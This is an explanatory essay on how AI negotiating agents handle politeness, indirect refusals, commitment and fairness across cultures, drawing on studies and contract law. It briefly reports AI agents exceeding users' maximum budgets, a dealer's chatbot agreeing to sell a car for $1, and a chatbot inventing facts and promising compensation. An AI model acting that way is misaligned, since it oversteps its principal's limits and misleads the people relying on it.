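| Softened | "Thank you for the offer. I'm sorry, but $8.20 is too low for us, as four weeks is a rush for a small workshop. Could you use eight weeks at $9.00?" | The buyer gets a clear answer, a reason and another offer. | Some buyers may take the apology as a sign that the seller will give way. |
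| Hinted | "Four weeks is a tight schedule for us. With eight weeks, we would be comfortable at $9.00." | The buyer can drop the $8.20 without anyone having refused it. | The buyer may think that $8.20 is still under discussion. |

The seller's mandate requires a reason and an alternative with every refusal, so the softened version is the best default. The plain version doesn't meet this requirement, and the hint works only if the buyer notices that nobody has mentioned $8.20 again. An agent could use more hints with a buyer who also uses them.

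Politeness can also lead an agent to say something false. "I'm afraid we can't go that low" is gentler than "we won't" because it attributes the refusal to circumstances. But the seller's limit for four weeks is $8.00, so she could sell at $8.20, and the buyer may rely on the claim that she can't. The agent could instead say "Too low for us", which is polite and true.

### Is the theory too Western?

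Brown and Levinson meant their theory to apply everywhere, with weights that vary by culture. Critics object that the two wishes themselves, especially the wish for freedom from interference, reflect a Western idea of the individual. The linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide made this case using Japanese, whose speakers must choose forms that fit the relationship even when a remark threatens nobody. If they are right, an agent that becomes polite only when it has to refuse will sound wrong in all its other messages.

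*Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not expect others to accept, and refuse things they may want. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a guest who refuses food, and refuses again when the host repeats the offer. In taarof, pressing someone who has said no shows respect, though in Brown and Levinson's terms it looks like an imposition.

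A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that the host's insistence serves positive face by making the guest feel valued. But if the theory can explain both pressing a guest and leaving him alone, an agent still needs to know the local custom to choose between them.

### Testing models on taarof

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models know the custom of taarof, using 450 short role plays. Most of them called for taarof. In one, a taxi driver ends a ride by saying "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. In about 30%, taarof would be out of place, as when an employee offers the boss a traditional drink and a refusal could seem disrespectful.

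| Who answered | Correct when taarof was called for | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the foreigners. Someone who took every offer literally would produce much the same pattern, doing well where directness was right and badly elsewhere. (Each human group had only 11 people, who answered 30 scenarios each.)

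The models did much better when the scenarios were written in Persian. Where taarof was called for, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. But removing "in Iran" from the English version made little difference to the larger models, which suggests that the language affected them far more than the mention of Iran. An agent may therefore be most likely to misread an Iranian supplier who writes in English.

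An ordinary politeness score would not detect these mistakes. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were right for the situation. For example, replying "That's very kind, thank you so much!" to the taxi driver is polite but leaves him unpaid.

Some correct answers were also given for bad reasons. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because men customarily pay, although taarof required the same insistence from anyone offering. An agent that explained itself this way to a female buyer could cause the offence it was trying to avoid.

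Models can learn taarof. With twelve worked examples in its instructions, Llama 3 improved from 37.2% to 57.6% where taarof was called for. Training it on pairs of good and bad replies raised this to 79.5%, close to the native speakers. The trained model also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, which matters for bargaining because an agent that learned only that refusals can be ritual might keep pressing a buyer who meant no.

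The five models tested are now old. Each scenario asked for a single reply, although taarof usually takes several turns. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with people on 94% of a sample of 50. The test covered everyday manners far more than commercial haggling, so an agent with a high score might still be unable to tell a ritual discount from a real one.

### What "we will consider it carefully" means

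Suppose the seller's agent has offered eight weeks at $9.00, and the buyer in Seoul replies, "We will consider it carefully." Before reading the reply, the agent thought there was a 30% chance that the buyer would refuse. How much the reply should change that depends on how often such a buyer uses the phrase. These figures are invented:

| Buyer's style | Chance of the phrase if refusing | Chance of the phrase if interested |
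|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the phrase is a refusal:

Indirect: (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 = 56%

Direct: (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.03 ÷ 0.17 = 18%

A polite reply that stops short of refusing is a bad sign from an indirect buyer but a mildly good one from a direct buyer, who would probably have said no if he meant no.

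Usually the agent won't be sure whether a buyer is direct or indirect. After two blunt refusals in the earlier example, it put the chance of an indirect buyer at 21%. A refusing buyer would then use this phrase with probability 0.21 × 0.6 + 0.79 × 0.1, or about 0.2, the same as for an interested buyer. The chance of a refusal stays at roughly 30%, so the agent has learned almost nothing from the reply. It would learn more from what the buyer does next, such as whether he asks about packaging.

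### When to ask, and how

Whether the agent should ask what the buyer meant depends on how much a wrong guess would cost. Suppose the agent can either wait for the buyer's answer or give up on the later date and close at four weeks for $10.00. If the buyer was interested in the later date, giving up on it costs the seller $500, because she gains $2,500 from the later deal and $2,000 from the earlier one. If the buyer has already decided to refuse, waiting might lose the order, a risk that costs her, say, $400 on average.

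| Buyer's style | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from giving up on the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | $225 | $219 |
| Direct | $71 | $412 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice has an expected loss of $219 with the indirect buyer and $71 with the direct one. A question that always got a true answer would remove that loss, so asking is worth up to that amount with each buyer.

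But the question might offend the buyer. The seller valued parting on good terms at $400, so a one-in-four chance of spoiling that has an expected cost of $100. On these figures, the agent should ask the indirect buyer and not the direct one. If the chance of offending an indirect buyer were above about 55%, the question would cost more than it was worth with either buyer.

A buyer who is too polite to refuse may also be too polite to answer truthfully. If only 80% of answers are right, asking the indirect buyer is worth $130, and asking the direct buyer is worth nothing because the agent should wait whatever the answer.

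Good wording can make a question safer to ask and the answer more reliable. If the agent asks "Is that a no?", the buyer must refuse openly or give a misleading answer. The agent could instead write: "Eight weeks may be too long if you have a date to meet. Would you like me to keep the four-week option open as well?" A buyer who dislikes the later date can then refuse it by saying "yes, please" to the offer, while one who is interested in it can say there is no need.

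The agent should send such a question to the buyer without copying in his colleagues. It can also promise to keep both options open until Friday. If the buyer then doesn't reply, his silence suggests an answer, so he doesn't have to say no. The message should make clear, though, that silence commits nobody to a purchase.

### Repairing an offensive message

Software can also try to fix a rude message before it arrives. In *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues* (Hua, Qu and Haffari, 2024), GPT-3.5 played both sides of negotiations in Chinese. One side deliberately broke social norms in about 44% of turns. Another model, called a remediator, rewrote the offending messages before the other side read them. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with the best version of the remediator.

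| Topic | No violations | Violations left alone | Violations rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product sale | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| House price | 78% | 60% | 76% |
| Salary | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Rewriting recovered at least half of the lost deals on every topic. But the remediator knew in advance which messages to rewrite, so the experiment did not test the difficult task of noticing that a message will offend. The reader was also a model playing an offended person. Hua and colleagues tried the system with members of their own team, who preferred the rewritten sentences, but did not publish that trial.

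A current model could probably write better repairs than GPT-3.5, but it could also change the meaning along with the tone. If the seller's agent writes "no, we won't sell at $8.20" and a repair tool turns this into a hint about busy schedules, the buyer may never learn that the seller refused. The tool should therefore check that its rewrite keeps the same price, date and answer.

### Warmth between machines

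Vaccaro and colleagues gathered evidence on whether courtesy is useful when the reader is another agent, through a competition published in PNAS in 2026. For the competition, 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In a preliminary round, 254 agents each negotiated with every other agent over a used table. Then 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and together they completed 180,098 negotiations.

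Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The last two columns below use the researchers' estimates to compare two equally dominant agents, one 50 points warmer than the other.

| Exercise | Average deal rate | Change in the warmer agent's result, counting impasses | Change among completed deals only |
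|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | about +$6 | about −$6 |
| Used chair | 68% | about +$3 | no clear change |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises, but in three of them they got slightly worse terms in the deals they made. The extra deals outweighed the concessions because an impasse was worth nothing in the furniture sales and only 500 points in the contract exercises, where agents averaged between 1,600 and 1,900. A principal with a good alternative would gain less from avoiding an impasse.

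Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any exercise. It helped agents claim more money in the chair sale and more points in completed employment contracts, but had no clear effect on what they claimed in the table sale or the rental.

The two qualities can work together. MIT Sloan describes an agent named "Therapist 2.0" that was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much as it could. It reached deals, claimed value and left a good impression. Counterparts often walked away from a ruthless agent named "The Art of the Deal". Yet the 157 people who entered both rounds tended to make their agents colder and more dominant for the second.

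These findings are averages over many negotiations. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in agents' money and points, so an agent's manner poorly predicts how any single negotiation will end. The designers also chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

The competition does not answer the main question for a seller writing to another country. The agents' designers came from more than 40 countries, but the agents all ran on one model and were instructed to behave as if they had never learned anything about negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare bargaining norms. A reserved, formal letter may be considerate in some places and still score low for friendliness. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so it could not affect later orders.

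Even among machines, the benefit may not carry over to other models. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) compared five models' responses to polite and impolite prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, and found that the effects varied by language and model. The balance of power could matter too. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold to it.

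### Anger

Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) summarise earlier research, noting that anger often wins concessions in deal-making but can also make people want to retaliate. Adam, Shirako and Maddux tested whether culture affects which reaction is stronger.

In one experiment, 155 students at an American university played sellers of mobile phones. They believed they were bargaining with another student by computer, but the buyer was a program that made everyone the same series of offers. Some students also received messages saying that their offers made the buyer really angry. European American students conceded more when they received these messages, while Asian and Asian American students conceded less.

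A further experiment with 182 students suggests that people's reactions to anger depend on whether they think expressing it is acceptable. The researchers told some students that people usually express anger in negotiations and that it was acceptable here, and told others the opposite. Either message removed the difference between the Asian and Asian American students and the European Americans. Both groups conceded about the same amount when told anger was acceptable, and both conceded less when told it was unacceptable. An agent can learn what people consider acceptable from the particular negotiation, without guessing at anyone's ancestry.

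All these participants studied at one kind of institution in one country, and the Asian group combined people from China, South Korea, Vietnam, the United States and elsewhere. The effect of anger also depends on who expresses it. In *Not all anger is created equal* (2013), angry East Asian negotiators won more cooperation than angry European Americans, but only from people who held the stereotype that East Asians rarely show emotion. None of this shows how people react to anger that they know comes from a machine.

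The seller's agent has little reason to display anger. Nobody at the workshop is angry, so the display would be false, and it could lose her the sale. Anger is useful because it shows that one side is near its limit, and if the seller is near hers, the agent can say so calmly.

### Sending the terms separately

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by having agents attach a short form to every message, with fields for the quantity, date and price, and for whether the sender accepts, declines or is undecided. The buyer's agent would then read "declined" however gentle the wording of the message. Eom and Khandwekar's agents worked in a similar way, and Gemini's sellers still softened more of their refusals in Korean than in English.

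But a hint is useful because it lets people refuse without saying no, and the form removes that advantage. Once a field reads "declined", the buyer's manager can look up the record and see that a small workshop turned the company down. People who prefer to hint may choose "undecided" to avoid this, which makes the field as ambiguous as the sentence it was supposed to clarify.

A form can also make a tentative offer look firm, so negotiators who use offers to explore would need a label such as "exploratory". A form would still convey hints made through the offers themselves, because a buyer's agent can compare four weeks at $10.50 with eight weeks at $9.00 at least as easily in a form as in a letter.

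Remarks that fit none of the form's fields are easier to miss. Suppose the buyer writes in the letter that he is opening a new shop in ten weeks. This suggests he can wait eight weeks for the cups, a delay worth $1,000 to the buyer and seller combined, but an agent that reads only the form will miss it. Agents should read both the form and the letter. They could also replace "declined" with "no longer under discussion", which lets the software move on without recording who refused. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand whether the form or the letter counts if they conflict.

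## Making clear what binds and when

Suppose the buyer in Seoul writes, "Eight weeks at $9.00 is agreed." The seller's agent can tell that the buyer likes the deal, but not whether the seller should start buying clay. A negotiator who uses a word such as "agreed" or "final" may be saying that they won't concede any further, promising something while the talks continue, or entering a contract that a court would enforce. Customs differ over all three kinds of commitment, so an agent can translate every word correctly and still misjudge what the other side will do next.

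### "This is our final price"

Some traders call a price final only when they would rather lose the deal than change it. For others, calling a price final is an ordinary step in haggling, and both sides expect at least one more offer.

Suppose the buyer says that $9.00 is his final price for four weeks. Accepting would earn the seller $1,000. If the phrase is only a ritual, the agent can hold out for $9.60, which would earn her $1,600. If the buyer means it, holding out has an even chance of losing the order, so it earns her $500 on average. With *q* as the chance that the phrase is a ritual, holding out earns

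1,600*q* + 500(1 − *q*) = 500 + 1,100*q*

which beats accepting only if *q* is above about 45%. An agent that always takes final prices literally gives money away to people who use the phrase loosely. An agent that never does will drive away people who mean it.

Changing another term often makes the guess unnecessary. Here the agent could leave the four-week price alone and offer eight weeks at $8.40. The buyer would gain $3.10 a cup instead of $3.00, and the seller $1.90 instead of $1.00. He wouldn't have to go back on his word, because he said nothing about eight weeks.

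The agent should call its price final only when it won't go lower, because a buyer who sees it lower a "final" price will probably ignore the next claim that a price is final.

### Sending a delegate who can't give way

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One way is to send a delegate who can't change their orders.

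Suppose the seller tells her agent to refuse any price below $11.50 for the next four weeks, then goes where nobody can reach her. The buyer would pay up to $12.00, so he gains 50 cents a cup if he accepts $11.50 and nothing if he doesn't. If he believes the agent will hold to the limit, he does better to accept, and the seller earns $3,500 instead of the $2,000 she would get at $10.00.

If he thinks the limit is a bluff, he will wait for a concession that never comes, and both sides will get nothing. If she could otherwise expect $10.00, the fixed order leaves her better off on average only when the chance that he believes it and accepts is above 2,000 ÷ 3,500, or about 57%. He also has to learn of the limit before he commits. If he has already sent a delegate with orders to pay no more than $9.00, the talks will fail even if each side believes the other.

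An AI agent can hold firm to a limit and still not be believed. The Gemini buyers that treated their English target prices as hard limits mostly ended up with no deal, but other agents sometimes exceed their limits. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone went well over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was mid-range. A buyer who knows this may keep pushing an agent that says it can't go lower.

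A signed mandate could prove what the seller ordered, but not that she would refuse to change it if the buyer called. In the mandate, she also tells the agent to come back to her with questions, so the buyer would be right to expect some flexibility. A buyer left with 50 cents a cup may not order again. The tactic better suits a seller who is hard to reach and sells only once.

### Promises made before there is a contract

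During talks, people promise to hold a price for a few days, or treat a point as settled while they discuss the rest. Haim and colleagues' coloured-chip game showed that some of these promises are more reliable than others.

An agreement in principle is especially easy to misread. Craver, in *How to Conduct Effective Transnational Negotiations*, writes that managers in the United States and England can usually commit their firms alone, while in Japan and China most final decisions are made by consensus. A manager there who says "agreed" may therefore mean he will recommend the deal to his colleagues. Craver relies partly on country-by-country business guides and does not test the claim, so the agent should ask the buyer who approves the order.

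Suppose it doesn't ask, and the seller spends $1,500 on clay and glaze that she can't use for anything else. The manager's colleagues then turn the order down. Whether she can recover any of that money depends on whose law applies:

- In England, since the House of Lords decided *Walford v Miles* in 1992, either side can generally leave the talks at any time and for any reason.
- France's Civil Code requires good faith in starting, conducting and ending negotiations, but damages for bad faith don't cover the profit that the contract would have brought.
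- German courts can award wasted costs if one side led the other to think the contract was certain and then pulled out without good reason. South Korea's Supreme Court has treated similar conduct as a civil wrong.

Even under the stricter rules, the seller might recover her $1,500 but probably not the $2,500 she expected to earn. The phrase "agreed in principle" may also not be enough to make a contract seem certain.

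Her agent can make the opposite mistake. Suppose it gives the buyer until Friday to accept eight weeks at $9.20, then withdraws on Thursday because another customer wants the kiln. The English courts allowed something very similar in *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), where a seller had promised to leave an offer open until Friday but sold the property to someone else on Thursday. In Germany, an offer binds the person who makes it unless they say otherwise, and a buyer used to that rule could well see the withdrawal as bad faith.

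### When messages become a contract

The United Nations (1980) Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, or CISG, sets common rules for sales between parties whose places of business are in different member countries, unless the parties exclude it. It leaves out most consumer purchases but covers goods the seller has yet to make. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on trade law, lists 97 member countries, including South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. The United Kingdom, India and Indonesia have not joined.

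Under the CISG, a proposal to a particular person is an offer if it identifies the goods, fixes the quantity and price or a way to determine them, and shows that the sender intends to be bound if it is accepted. The contract usually doesn't have to be in writing. This creates a risk for an agent that uses offers to learn what the other side prefers. If it asks whether the buyer would prefer 1,000 cups in four weeks at $10.50 or in eight weeks at $9.20, and he replies "eight weeks, agreed", he can argue that he and the seller have a contract.

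Now suppose the agent clearly does make an offer: 1,000 cups in eight weeks at $9.20 each, ending on Friday.

| Buyer's reply | Likely effect under the CISG |
|---|---|
| "Agreed." | There is a contract as soon as the reply reaches the seller. |
| "Agreed, at $9.00." | He has rejected the offer and made a new one. |
| "Agreed. Plain cartons, please." | There may be a contract that includes plain cartons, if the change is minor and the seller doesn't object promptly. |
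| "We will consider it carefully." | There is no contract. The offer stays open until Friday, unless the seller's side knows that he means no. |
| No reply | There is no contract, because silence alone is not acceptance. |

The second reply can surprise negotiators who use offers to explore. When the buyer proposes $9.00, he ends the seller's $9.20 offer and can't accept it later unless she renews it. If he thinks every earlier proposal is still available, her refusal to go back to $9.20 will look to him like a broken promise.

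"Ending on Friday" is also ambiguous. Under the CISG, a party can't withdraw an offer if the offer indicates, through a fixed deadline or otherwise, that it is irrevocable, or if the other side has reasonably relied on it. A lawyer trained in Germany may read a deadline as a promise not to withdraw, while an English lawyer may read it only as the day the offer lapses. The agent should say which it means, for example "we won't withdraw this before Friday".

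Bargaining norms matter under this law mainly because of its rule on interpretation. A statement has the meaning its speaker intended if the other side knew that meaning or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, it means what a reasonable person of the same kind as the listener would have understood in the circumstances. So an agent that has worked out how this buyer says no shouldn't treat his refusal as leaving the offer open.

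A trade custom can bind parties who never mention it, but only if they knew or ought to have known of it and it is widely known and regularly observed in international trade of that type. A habit of one city's market, such as changing a price after calling it "final", would rarely qualify. The parties' own established practices also bind them, so a seller who has always let a buyer change confirmed orders may find it hard to stop without warning.

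### Reopening a signed contract

Business guides often contrast people who see a contract as the end of bargaining with people who see it as the start of a relationship in which the terms may change. Craver makes a related distinction between negotiators who accept ambiguous wording that pleases both sides and those who want every term explicit because they expect ambiguity to cause disputes.

A survey published in 1998 provides some direct evidence for the contrast. Jeswald Salacuse asked people from 12 countries whether their goal in negotiating was a contract or a relationship. About 74% of the Spanish respondents chose a contract, compared with 33% of the Indian ones. But the samples from individual countries were small, and a stated goal doesn't show who later asks to change the price.

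Business practice fits the contrast less well. Stewart Macaulay interviewed businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin for a 1963 study and found that businesspeople often settled problems without looking at the contract. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be free to cancel if they paid the seller's major expenses. The guides usually put Americans like these on the "contract is final" side. The study is old and covered one state, but it suggests that how well two firms know each other may matter as much as where they come from.

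Suppose the buyer and seller have signed for eight weeks at $9.00, and the clay for each cup then costs 60 cents more. The seller's gain falls from $2.50 to $1.90. She may expect a good partner to share the increase, while the buyer may think she is breaking her word by asking. His agent would serve him badly by answering her request with a legal threat, or by treating it as an entitlement and paying.

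The CISG lets the parties change a contract by mere agreement, so a buyer's agent that replies "of course, 30 cents more is no problem" may have changed the contract. The agent's mandate should therefore state what it may agree to after signing. The contract can require changes to be in writing, but a party may lose that protection if its conduct suggests that unwritten changes are acceptable and the other party relies on that conduct.

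A review clause could suit both views of a contract. For example, the two sides could agree to discuss the price if the cost of clay rises by more than 50 cents a cup, and to keep it at $9.00 unless both agree to change it. The seller can then raise the subject without seeming to break a promise, and the buyer knows the most he will have to pay.

### Contracts made by software

Under the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template for national laws, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, even when the outcome is unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution.

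An optional article gives that person some protection. The other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Gilbert + Tobin reproduce a social media post in which a car dealer's chatbot agrees to sell a new Chevrolet for $1 and calls this "a legally binding offer". A buyer should know that no dealer would expect its chatbot to agree to that price.

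The cup seller has a weaker case if her agent breaks its limit and sells at $7.80 for four weeks. The buyer can't see that the cups cost her $8.00, and $7.80 may seem to him like a good but ordinary price. A court might also decide that she could have expected this, since agents are known to exceed their limits. Her private instructions to the agent won't necessarily release her from the sale.

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview doesn't show whether any country has done so, because it has no column for the Model Law. The Commonwealth's *Model Law on Digital Trade* (2025) also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, but it too is a template that countries would have to enact.

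Recent court decisions address only parts of the problem. In a Chinese case that Sixth Tone reported, a chatbot invented a university campus, promised to compensate the user if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He did, and in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the promise did not bind the developer, which had not authorised the chatbot to express intentions on the developer's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The cup seller could not easily use the same defence, because she authorised her agent to make offers.

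On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as having accessed Amazon's computers. Like the Model Law, this approach focuses on the person using the software rather than the software itself. But the case concerned computer-access law, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court ruled on the facts presented. The court did not decide when an agent's "agreed" makes a contract.

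Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary contract law is adequate for AI agents. The American Arbitration Association, which sells dispute-resolution services, argues that existing law is ill-equipped for autonomous agents, according to Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*. UNCITRAL, in its guide to the Model Law, starts from the assumption that existing rules can apply. That seems right for a simple sale within the agent's mandate. Rules that depend on what a person knew are harder to apply if only software read the messages. For example, if the seller's agent estimated a 56% chance that a message was a polite refusal, it is unclear whether the seller knew that the buyer meant no. UNCITRAL considered a rule on users' states of mind but left the matter to judges.

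### A confirmation protocol

Two sides can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing at the start how they will make a deal:

1. Label every proposal. Nobody can accept an *exploratory* one. A *conditional* one takes effect only if something else happens, such as a manager's approval. The other side can accept a *binding* one as it stands, until a stated time.
2. Before anyone commits, put all the terms in one message and have the other side confirm them.
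3. Have each side name the person who can approve the deal and say whether that person has done so.
4. Set a period in which both principals approve or decline the terms as written, without adding demands. If either stays silent, there is no deal.

On Monday, the seller's agent writes, "Just to explore, would four weeks at $10.50 or eight weeks at $9.20 suit you better?" The buyer answers that eight weeks is possible at about $8.80. Because the agent labeled its question as exploratory, the buyer can't form a contract by accepting either option, and the agent doesn't treat his reply as an offer.

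On Tuesday, the agent proposes 1,000 cups in plain cartons, delivered eight weeks after both sides approve, at $9.00 each, with payment 30 days after delivery. It labels the offer conditional because the seller's mandate doesn't cover payment that late. The buyer agrees in principle but says his purchasing manager must approve. The agent records this as a second condition and tells the seller not to buy clay yet. It then restates the terms, names both approvers and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on Thursday in Seoul. Both approve on Wednesday, and each side gains $2,500.

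If the manager had declined, the seller would have lost two days but no clay. She would also have had little reason to complain, since she had learned from the protocol that nothing was certain.

The protocol's delay can also cost the seller money. Suppose that without the protocol there is a 10% chance that the agent mistakes a tentative yes for a deal and the seller wastes $1,500, an expected loss of $150. With it, there is a 4% chance that the buyer finds another supplier while waiting, an expected loss of $100. There may also be a 5% chance that the formality spoils the $400 of goodwill, which adds an expected loss of $20. On these invented figures, the protocol saves the seller $30 on average. For an order of 100 cups, the expected losses from a mistaken deal and a lost buyer fall to $15 and $10, but the expected loss of goodwill stays at $20, so the protocol would cost $15 more than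 it saved.

Small orders could use the opposite default, in which a deal stands unless someone objects quickly. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) includes clauses that firms could adapt for this. Under one option, an "unexpected outcome" from a firm's system binds the firm unless it promptly gives notice that it disowns the outcome. The terms are a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved, and much depends on how the firms define "unexpected". If it means anything outside the user's own settings, the seller could cancel the $7.80 sale because of a limit the buyer can't see. A definition based on what both sides could reasonably expect protects the buyer better.

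The protocol also weakens the kind of commitment Schelling described, because a buyer who knows that the seller will review the deal knows that the seller can overrule her agent.

The loss of warmth is harder to measure. Reading the terms back may seem sensible to one buyer and distrustful to another, especially if he thinks he has just begun a friendship. The agent can give an honest reason that blames neither side: "I'm an AI agent, so I check every order with both of you before anyone relies on it." It can also put the terms on a separate page and keep the letter friendly. After a few orders, the two sides may need only a line saying "the usual terms", which by then will mean the same to both.

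## Reaching a division when standards of fairness differ

With a confirmation protocol, the buyer and seller know when they have a deal, but they may still disagree about which price is fair. Talks can fail over this even when both sides' standards are reasonable and they understand each other perfectly. Much of the evidence on how such standards vary among people comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split that the other can only accept or reject. Language models also played this game in the tests of Indian languages.

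### What people offer and refuse

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses in which proposers offered 41.5% of the money on average and half was the most common offer. The lowest offer that responders would accept averaged 27.1%, and they rejected about 16% of offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer almost nothing.

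Until the late 1990s nearly all the players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played anonymously for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to almost three fifths. Some of the groups show how little the size of the offers reveals about refusals:

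| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | not comparable (responders saw made-up offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

In ultimatum game experiments, nearly half of the Tsimane offers were 30% or less, and none of these were refused. The Hadza rejected 9 of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt. An agent therefore can't assume that a generous opening offer will be accepted.

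Two features of a society explained much of the variation. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets, and where they depended more on cooperating with people outside their family to make a living. A person's own sex, age, education or wealth did not consistently predict how they played. Fear of rejection doesn't seem to fully explain the offers. In every group with at least one rejection, proposers offered more on average than the amount that would have earned them the most money, though cautious people might do that to reduce the risk of rejection.

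A second round with 2,148 people from 15 populations, five of which were in the first round, supported the link between market involvement and higher offers. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, measured market involvement by the share of calories that households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. An extra 20 percentage points was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 points higher. Belonging to a world religion (Islam or Christianity) was associated with offers about 6 to 10 points higher, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. These are correlations, so they can't establish that markets or religions made people fairer.

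The cup seller and a buyer in Seoul are unlikely to differ this much, since both live by trade. Earlier experiments with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta found little variation between the cities. Offers also vary within groups. Hadza in large camps offered 40% on average, while those in small camps offered 27%.

People can refuse the same offer for different reasons. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, compared how people responded to offers with how they divided money when the other person couldn't refuse. Some of those who rejected low offers shared fairly themselves, while others seemed to act out of spite. So the agent shouldn't conclude that a buyer who rejects a price is defending a principle.

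A sale also differs from the game, in which the researchers supplied the money and both players knew how much there was. The seller has paid for clay and done the work, and the buyer has found the customers, so each can claim to deserve more than half. They also don't know each other's numbers. The ultimatum game can show that people will give up money over an unfair split, but not which standard of fairness they will use for a contract.

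### Four rules for the same choice

Reasonable principles of fairness can lead to different deals. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. The two players, here a buyer and a seller, must each choose Plan A or Plan B. If both choose A, the buyer gets 4 and the seller gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

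Economists have proposed many rules for choosing among good deals. Four of the best known give three different answers here:

| Rule | What it aims for | Choice | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total gain | Plan A | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | The best result for whoever gains less | Plan B | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | A fair coin | 3 on average | 1.5 on average |
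| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same fraction for each side of the most it could get | A fair coin | 3 on average | 1.5 on average |

To check the Nash rule, let *q* be the chance of Plan A. The buyer then expects 2 + 2*q* and the seller 2 − *q*, so the product is

(2 + 2*q*)(2 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q* − 2*q*²

The product is largest when *q* is one half, at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either plan alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the same coin because it gives each side 75% of the most they could get, which is 4 for the buyer and 2 for the seller.

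The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both need a common scale for the two sides' gains. Suppose each of the seller's points is worth five of the buyer's, because she runs a small workshop and needs the money more. In the buyer's units, Plan A now gives the buyer 4 and the seller 5, and Plan B gives the buyer 2 and the seller 10. The utilitarian rule switches to Plan B, and the egalitarian rule to Plan A. The other two rules still choose the coin, so they are useful when nobody can compare how much a gain matters to each side.

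These rules also have weaknesses. Under the Nash rule, one side can end up worse off after the available deals improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice can change when a deal that nobody would have picked disappears. No rule in the table has every property theorists wanted, so two principals can disagree about which is best even if neither is confused or greedy.

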